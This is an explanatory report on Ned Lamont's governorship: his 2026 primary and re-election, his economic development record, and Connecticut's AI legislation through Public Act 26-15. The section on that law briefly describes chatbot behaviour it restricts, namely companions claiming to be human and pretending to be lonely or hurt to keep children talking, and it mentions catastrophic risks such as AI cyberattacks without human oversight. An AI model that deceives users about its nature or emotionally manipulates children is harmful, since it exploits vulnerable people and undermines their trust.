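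The 2022 election is the best evidence that Lamont had become more popular in his own right. He faced the same opponent as in 2018, and his margin grew from 3 points to 13. The national mood had favored him in 2018, but in 2022 a Democrat was in the White House, which usually hurts Democratic candidates in a midterm.

### A challenge from the left

By 2025 Lamont's main opponents in the Democratic Party thought he was too cautious with the surpluses and too protective of the rich. That June he vetoed two bills that many of them had worked for. One would have pushed towns to plan for more affordable housing and loosened some local zoning rules. Suburban officials said it took too much control away from them. Lamont signed a revised version in November. The other bill would have paid unemployment benefits to striking workers, a measure he had also blocked the year before.

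Elliott began his campaign in July. He promised to seek a 4 percent surtax on income above $1 million, modeled on one in Massachusetts. He also promised to seek a state-run health insurance option and state financing for towns that wanted their own power companies.

Lamont and other moderates replied that wealthy residents would leave, an argument they had been making for years, as CT Mirror reported in 2024. Elliott's remark supports both sides, because if a few people can pay for a great deal, the state also loses a great deal when a few of them move, and many people in the commuter towns near New York could. But Massachusetts raised more than $2 billion from its surtax in the first full fiscal year, about twice what it had budgeted, so any departures there were too few to stop the tax from raising large sums. That weakens Lamont's prediction, though the result could differ in a smaller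 state whose richest taxpayers often work elsewhere.

At the party convention in May 2026, Lamont won 75 percent of the vote and Elliott won 25 percent, Lopez reported in *Gov. Ned Lamont accepts Democratic endorsement for state governor* (2026). Elliott's share was enough to force a primary, the first against a sitting Connecticut governor since 1978.

Connecticut Public's *CT Gov. Ned Lamont defeats Josh Elliott in Democratic primary* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the race. Elliott ran television commercials mocking Lamont's wealth, and Lamont did not answer them for weeks, which worried some Democratic insiders. Lamont then ran an ad accusing Elliott of missing 240 votes in the legislature, without mentioning that he had missed them over ten years and mostly in committee. Elliott responded with a commercial in which a young mother compared politicians to diapers that needed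 changing. At least one voter told him she had stopped supporting him because of that commercial.

On 11 August Lamont won the primary with about two-thirds of the vote. Democrats were restless that summer, and on the same day they rejected John Larson, a longtime congressman from the Hartford area. Lamont may have avoided the same result because nearly every union group, including the state AFL-CIO, backed him despite his veto of the strike bill. Unions had done well under him in other ways, especially through the 2019 minimum wage law. The Working Families Party, a labor-backed group that had helped Elliott win his House seat, stayed out of the primary.

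A third of the vote is still a lot to lose to a little-known legislator. Two voters at Elliott's election-night party said Lamont generally did a good job but they were not enthusiastic about a third term. That fits a University of New Hampshire poll from May 2025, in which 44 percent of Connecticut voters said he should not run again.

### The third win

Ryan Fazio, a 36-year-old state senator from Greenwich, attacked Lamont from the other direction, saying that Lamont had "raised taxes and public benefits charges" until Connecticut had the third-highest electricity rates and taxes in the country. The public benefits charge is the part of an electric bill that pays for state energy programs, such as help for customers who cannot afford their bills.

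Fazio had a point about electricity, which costs far more in Connecticut than in most states. Lamont is only partly responsible, though, because all of New England pays high prices for natural gas, which fuels many of its power plants. The evidence for Fazio's charge about taxes is more mixed, because Lamont widened the sales tax in his first year and later signed a mileage tax on heavy trucks, but he also cut income taxes.

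Lamont replied by pointing to those cuts. In May 2026 he said the legislature had delivered hundreds of millions of dollars in new tax relief, and Republicans answered that he had "broken those promises", according to Craven (2026), in *'Promises kept.' Gov. Lamont touts tax relief as campaign season starts*. The same household budget could support both claims, since a tax cut does little for a family whose rent and electric bill have risen by more.

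Trump was also a problem for Fazio. While running for the Senate in a swing district, Fazio had refused to say how he voted in presidential elections. When he expected a Republican primary for governor, he told the party he had voted for Trump all three times. The primary never took place, and he was left on record as a Trump voter in a state where Trump was very unpopular.

Sacred Heart University's *State of the Connecticut Gubernatorial Race Poll* (2026), taken in late July, found Lamont leading Fazio 49.7 percent to 29.5 percent. Elliott also led Fazio, with 44 percent, so most of Lamont's support in that poll would have gone to another Democrat.

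On 3 November Lamont won easily. Connecticut Daily Intel reported an early count of 58.8 percent for him in *Lamont wins third term as Connecticut governor, defeating Republican Ryan Fazio* (2026). A fuller count has him at 59.6 percent, with 772,250 votes to Fazio's 524,233, the best result for a Democratic candidate for governor since 1958. If he serves the full term, he will be the state's longest-serving governor since statehood.

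In 2026 Lamont gained about 62,000 votes on almost the same turnout as in 2022, while the Republican total fell by 22,000. But his party was gaining everywhere. William Tong, the Democratic attorney general, won 806,756 votes on the same ballot, about 34,500 more than Lamont, and Fazio won nearly 55,000 more votes than Tong's Republican opponent. So Lamont did slightly worse than another well-known Democrat in the same conditions. The national reaction against Trump probably explains more of Lamont's gain than anything Lamont did in his second term as governor.

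### What he wants from a third term

The day after the election, Lamont said that housing and family life should cost less and that he wanted young people to "see a place for themselves in this state" (Newsroom America, *Lamont Thanks Voters After Re-Election as Revolution Wind Goes Fully Online*, 2026). Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm, began full commercial operation the same day. It should supply about 5 percent of the state's electricity, and Lamont said it would help lower utility costs.

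His platform included universal pre-kindergarten, lower health insurance premiums for middle- and low-income families, and permanent protection of 21 percent of the state's land as open space, according to FOX 5 New York's *Ned Lamont wins Connecticut Democratic primary for governor, AP projects* (2026). His campaign also promised more state money for special education and more housing, in cooperation with towns. These plans are expensive, and Udoma's *CT Gov. Lamont previews third-term agenda* (2026) reported that he also wanted to hold down taxes and keep the budget stable. He can do all of this only if the surpluses last or he finds savings elsewhere.

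Lamont's third term begins on 6 January 2027, and he has all but ruled out a fourth. Democrats in the legislature may not share his caution about taxes. They have long talked about taxing the wealthy to pay for relief for everyone else, but Phaneuf (2026) noted in *Blue wave in CT legislature may test Lamont on taxing the rich* that so far it had been only talk.

The election gave Democrats in the legislature more room to override Lamont's vetoes. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 24 senators and 101 representatives. Before the election, Democrats held 25 seats in the Senate and 102 in the House, so Lamont needed only two Democrats in either chamber to protect a veto, provided the Republicans sided with him. Democrats will now hold 33 and 116 seats, and he will need ten Democrats in the Senate or sixteen in the House.

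## What has Lamont done as governor about technology and economic development?

Lamont has approached economic development largely by pitching Connecticut to employers. In February 2019, a month after taking office, he recruited Indra Nooyi, the former chief executive of PepsiCo and his classmate at the Yale School of Management, to help lead the Connecticut Economic Resource Center. This public-private body, renamed AdvanceCT in 2020, recruits employers and tries to keep those already in the state. Lamont also hired David Lehman, a Goldman Sachs partner, as his economic development commissioner.

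Lamont's administration started from a weak position. General Electric had moved its headquarters from Fairfield to Boston in 2016, and in June 2019 United Technologies announced a merger that would take its headquarters from Farmington to the Boston area. Lamont hoped to attract digital media and financial technology companies, a reasonable aim because ESPN and NBC Sports already had studios in Connecticut and many residents worked in insurance, banking and hedge funds.

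Company moves into and out of Connecticut did not follow the plan very closely. In 2021, the tobacco company Philip Morris International announced that it would move its headquarters from New York to Stamford and bring about 200 jobs. In 2023, Lego announced that it would move its North American headquarters, with more than 700 employees, from Enfield to Boston.

### Subsidies and tax breaks

Lamont's predecessor, Dannel Malloy, had offered large companies loans and grants up front, but Lehman preferred to pay companies after they had hired people. Under JobsCT, a program that Lamont and the legislature created in 2021, a company that adds at least 25 jobs in certain industries can get back part of the state income tax withheld from its new employees' pay. Paying later means the state loses less if a company breaks its promises, but the state may still reward hiring that would have happened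 anyway.

In the same year, Lamont signed a tax break for data centers. A company that invests at least $200 million, or $50 million in certain poorer areas, pays no sales or property tax on its data center for 20 years, or for 30 years if it makes a larger investment. Large data centers did not quickly follow. Residents fought proposals in Groton and other towns, and the tax break does little about Connecticut's high electricity prices, which matter a great deal to data centers.

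Lamont has since put more emphasis on research. In 2025 he announced about $50 million in state money for quantum technology and life sciences in New Haven, where Yale provides much of the expertise. It is too early to judge that investment by the jobs it creates. He also moved more routine state services online, such as registering a company and renewing a driver's license. This saves people time but probably has little effect on where a large employer locates.

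The overall results are modest. Connecticut had about 1.69 million payroll jobs when Lamont took office and about 1.71 million in 2025, an increase of little more than 1 percent, while the national total grew by about 6 percent. The pandemic explains some of the lost years, but it affected every state. Connecticut also has an aging population and expensive housing, so employers often struggled to fill the jobs they had, a problem that attracting another headquarters would not have solved.

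CNBC's annual ranking of states for business is a poor guide to Lamont's record. Connecticut rose from 35th in 2019 to 24th in 2021, then fell to 39th in 2022. A state's economy does not change that much in a year, and CNBC changes the weights in its formula from year to year.

### His wife's investments

In 2022, Bob Stefanowski accused Lamont of conflicts of interest involving companies backed by Oak HC/FT, the venture capital firm that Ann Lamont co-founded. One was Sema4, a Stamford genetic-testing company that the state had hired for Covid-19 testing. The Lamonts said they would give any profit from the investment to charity.

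The overlap was a good reason for disclosure, but it does not show that Lamont steered work to the company. The promise to donate the profits addressed the couple's own gain but could not remove the conflict entirely, because the firm's other investors could still benefit from state business.

### The first fight over Senate Bill 2

Lamont's worry about driving companies away shaped his response to proposals to regulate artificial intelligence. In 2023 he signed a bill by Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, that required the state government to disclose its own use of AI. But the two disagreed when Maroney sought to regulate private companies.

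Maroney's Senate Bill 2 of 2024 covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, education and health care. Companies that developed or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as lending software that unlawfully disadvantages applicants of one race. The bill would also have required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and to watermark AI-generated content, according to *Setting the Stage*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank.

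The bill softened its general duty of care in several ways. A company that met the bill's specific requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. Until the middle of 2026, companies would also have had 60 days to correct any alleged violation, according to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Some small businesses that used AI would have been exempt from certain duties.

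Lamont's office said the state needed to "do this right" and not "stymie innovation". His administration thought the AI bill was premature and preferred a federal law or an agreement among several states. Maroney offered a compromise, but it did not satisfy the governor. Two days later, on 24 April, Senate Democrats passed the bill anyway, 24 to 12. Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) reported that no Republican voted for it.

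Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, and Maroney said Google had moved from opposition to neutrality. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents many small and mid-sized companies, opposed it. This split weakens the claim that the bill would have harmed the whole technology sector, but it fits the concern about smaller firms, since start-ups, unlike Microsoft, often cannot afford a compliance department.

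House Speaker Matt Ritter, a Democrat, did not want to choose between Maroney and Lamont. He said the administration would have to say openly that it would veto the bill. Lamont did, and the bill died in the House in May, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*. Maroney promised to return with a "better bill" and a "bigger coalition".

### A narrower bill fails in 2025

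Maroney's next version began with many of the same ideas. It would have required companies using high-risk systems to set up a risk management program, assess a system's impact before using it, and check at least once a year that it was not causing discrimination. A developer would have had to notify the attorney general if its system had probably discriminated against at least 1,000 people. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also describes a one-year grace period in which companies could correct violations.

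On 14 May, Maroney gave up most of this in a late-night deal with Republicans. The revised bill dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and exempted health care. It kept a requirement to tell consumers when they were dealing with AI. People turned down for a job, a loan or an apartment in a decision made partly by AI would also have been entitled to an explanation and a chance to correct wrong information and appeal.

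The Senate passed this version by 32 votes to 4. Ryan Fazio, who would run against Lamont the next year, voted no. Gary Winfield, a New Haven Democrat, voted yes but said the bill had "a glaring hole in it" without the discrimination provision. Maroney told Pluribus News that he was disappointed not to have built a large enough coalition to pass "the important parts of the bill".

Lamont was still not persuaded. Before the vote, he told reporters, "I just worry about every state going out and doing their own thing," according to CT Mirror. He expected "a patchwork quilt of regulations", with Connecticut's stricter than most. He also thought the state's existing consumer protection laws were "really strong", according to Craven (2025), in *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*.

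Daniel O'Keefe, by then Lamont's economic development commissioner and chief innovation officer, was blunter, saying the bill's message to companies would be "you can't innovate here. You can't take risks here." He also argued that a state with 1 percent of the country's population should not be among the first to regulate AI.

Maroney pointed to evidence that some algorithms disfavored applicants with Black-sounding names. "There are real harms that are happening," he said. When a Republican senator objected that Connecticut did not need to be first, Maroney replied, "This has never been about being first." He wanted to protect residents while helping them learn to use AI.

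Lamont argued more convincingly about the bill's timing than about the harm it would do. A company selling software nationally faces extra costs if every state writes different rules, and Colorado, which had passed a similar law in 2024, postponed its start in 2025 because of similar objections. But by May 2025 Maroney had removed the most demanding duties from the bill, and Lamont and O'Keefe offered little evidence that requiring a notice and an appeal would drive companies out of the state. Existing discrimination law also does little for rejected applicants who do not know that software contributed to the decision.

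The compromise created one new problem for small firms. The narrowed bill removed nearly all the exemptions, so every business with an AI system that dealt with consumers would have had to disclose it, according to CBIA, the state's main business association (*Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain*, 2025). For a shop with a chatbot on its website, however, this could have meant adding a one-sentence disclosure.

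Ritter again declined to call a vote, and this time he seemed to agree with Lamont. At a business forum in June, Ritter joked, "Are we going to regulate the moon next?" (Krechevsky, 2025, *At HBJ event, Lamont, Dem, GOP leaders express skepticism on AI regulation*). He and the Senate Republican leader both doubted that a comprehensive AI bill could pass in the future.

### What Lamont accepted in 2025

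Lamont did support AI training and a ban on sexual deepfakes, and both became law that year. The state budget provided $500,000 for an online AI academy and $100,000 for AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs. It also criminalized sharing fake intimate images of real people without their consent. The training money came to less than 20 cents per resident, a tiny amount for a state that presented AI skills as part of its economic future.

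A separate privacy law covered some of the same ground as Senate Bill 2. It gave people the right to opt out of having their personal data used in certain automated decisions and question the results, including decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and health care. Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* (2025) reports that people could also correct wrong information in housing cases. So companies in Connecticut were already facing new rules on automated decisions when Lamont warned against Maroney's.

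### The agreement of 2026

In 2026 Lamont proposed his own AI legislation, which would limit children's use of social media and chatbots and create a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new products under state supervision with some rules relaxed. Lamont and Maroney agreed to put parts of Lamont's two bills, Senate Bill 86 and House Bill 5037, into Maroney's Senate Bill 5, so Lamont could no longer veto Maroney's rules without also losing those parts of his own bills.

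The Senate passed the combined bill on 21 April by 32 votes to 4, and the House passed it on 1 May by 131 to 17. CT Mirror (2026) reported that several House Republicans said the changes had resolved their concerns about small businesses. Josh Elliott, who was then challenging Lamont for the Democratic nomination, co-sponsored the bill.

Lamont signed *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) on 27 May, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's record. Some law firms give the date as 29 May, and others as 2 June, when Lamont's office announced the signing.

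In 2025, Lamont had cited the risk of conflicting state laws as a reason to wait. A year later, he said in the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026), "We can no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing." Congress had still not passed a national AI law, and more states had passed their own, so Connecticut was less likely to stand alone. The bill had also changed, and Lamont was more willing to regulate when the main purpose was to protect children.

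### Chatbots and social media

The law, Public Act 26-15, covers AI companions, which it defines as systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user over multiple conversations. It excludes most customer-service bots, voice assistants and chatbots that can discuss only a video game. From January 2027, companies offering companions must try to detect when a user is at risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, and direct that user to help. They must also take reasonable steps to stop a companion from claiming to be human.

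If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must either constantly display a notice that it is not human or repeat the notice during long conversations, every three hours for adults and every hour for children. For users under 18, companies must also take measures to prevent sexual or romantic conversations and several techniques for keeping a child talking, such as having the chatbot pretend to be lonely or hurt when the child tries to leave.

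The social media rules start in January 2028. A platform will need a parent's permission before showing a child a feed chosen from the child's personal data. By default, it must limit such feeds to an hour a day and send no notifications about them between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. But the age check has a large gap, because a company that uses reasonable methods and still cannot tell whether someone is a child may treat that person as an adult. Bill Buckbee, a Republican representative, said the effort to protect children felt "more like theater". That is too harsh on the chatbot rules, which regulate how a product behaves, but a fair warning about rules that depend on knowing a user's age.

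### Hiring and layoffs

The hiring rules show most clearly what Lamont had resisted. They apply to AI tools that employers start using in October 2027 or later to help decide whom to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss. Before such a decision, the employer must tell the person in writing that it is using the tool, what the tool is for, and which personal data the tool will analyze. The employer does not have to explain a rejection or offer an appeal.

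| | Senate Bill 2, as the Senate passed it in 2025 | Public Act 26-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, education, loans, housing, legal and government services | Jobs |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons for a rejection | Yes | No |
| Right to correct data and appeal | Yes | No |
| AI companions | General notice that the user is dealing with AI | Suicide protocol, repeated notices and extra rules for children |
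| Frontier developers | No safety rules | Whistleblower protections |

Maroney did recover some protections against discrimination. An employer accused of discrimination cannot use the AI tool as a defense, and a court or the state's human rights commission may consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. Testing is not required, but an employer that skips it will have a weaker defense if a rejected applicant brings a complaint. Maroney's original bill would have made impact assessments compulsory.

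Companies that give the state notice of large layoffs must also disclose whether the layoffs are related to AI or another technological change. The bill that Lamont opposed in 2025 already included this provision and a state AI academy. The new law requires the academy to open by the end of 2026, with courses for teenagers, teachers, workers and small businesses.

Even the sandbox, the part of the law most directly intended to attract AI companies, had been proposed before. The first draft of Maroney's 2025 bill would have created one, and the version that passed the Senate would have required a plan for one, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. Lamont's office announced that Public Act 26-15 "establishes" a sandbox, but the act also requires only a plan. O'Keefe's department has until January 2028 to recommend the legislation needed to create the sandbox, so AI companies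 will not benefit from it for some time.

### Rules for the largest AI developers

The act's provisions on frontier developers apply to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that covers only very large models. These companies may not punish safety employees for reporting a serious danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous reporting system by January 2027 and share the reports with their directors at least quarterly.

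The danger has to involve a "catastrophic risk", such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. It must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. But the Connecticut General Assembly set the maximum fine at $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for companies of this size. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to comply, which is a more serious threat.

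These rules help employees raise concerns, but they do not require developers to assess or reduce the risks of their models. In July 2026, after Illinois required developers to assess the risk of mass casualties and major property damage, Maroney and the two Democratic leaders of the Senate called for "stricter public safety requirements for AI developers" in the 2027 session (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Sens. Looney, Duff, and Maroney Praise Illinois Passage of Tough A.I. Law*, 2026).

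Lamont does not appear to have responded publicly. His old objection to going first would be harder to make, because the senators want to follow New York, California and Illinois. Larger Democratic majorities will also make a veto easier to override. Public Act 26-15 created a working group to propose rules for general-purpose AI models. The governor appoints two of its members, and its report is due by 1 February 2027.
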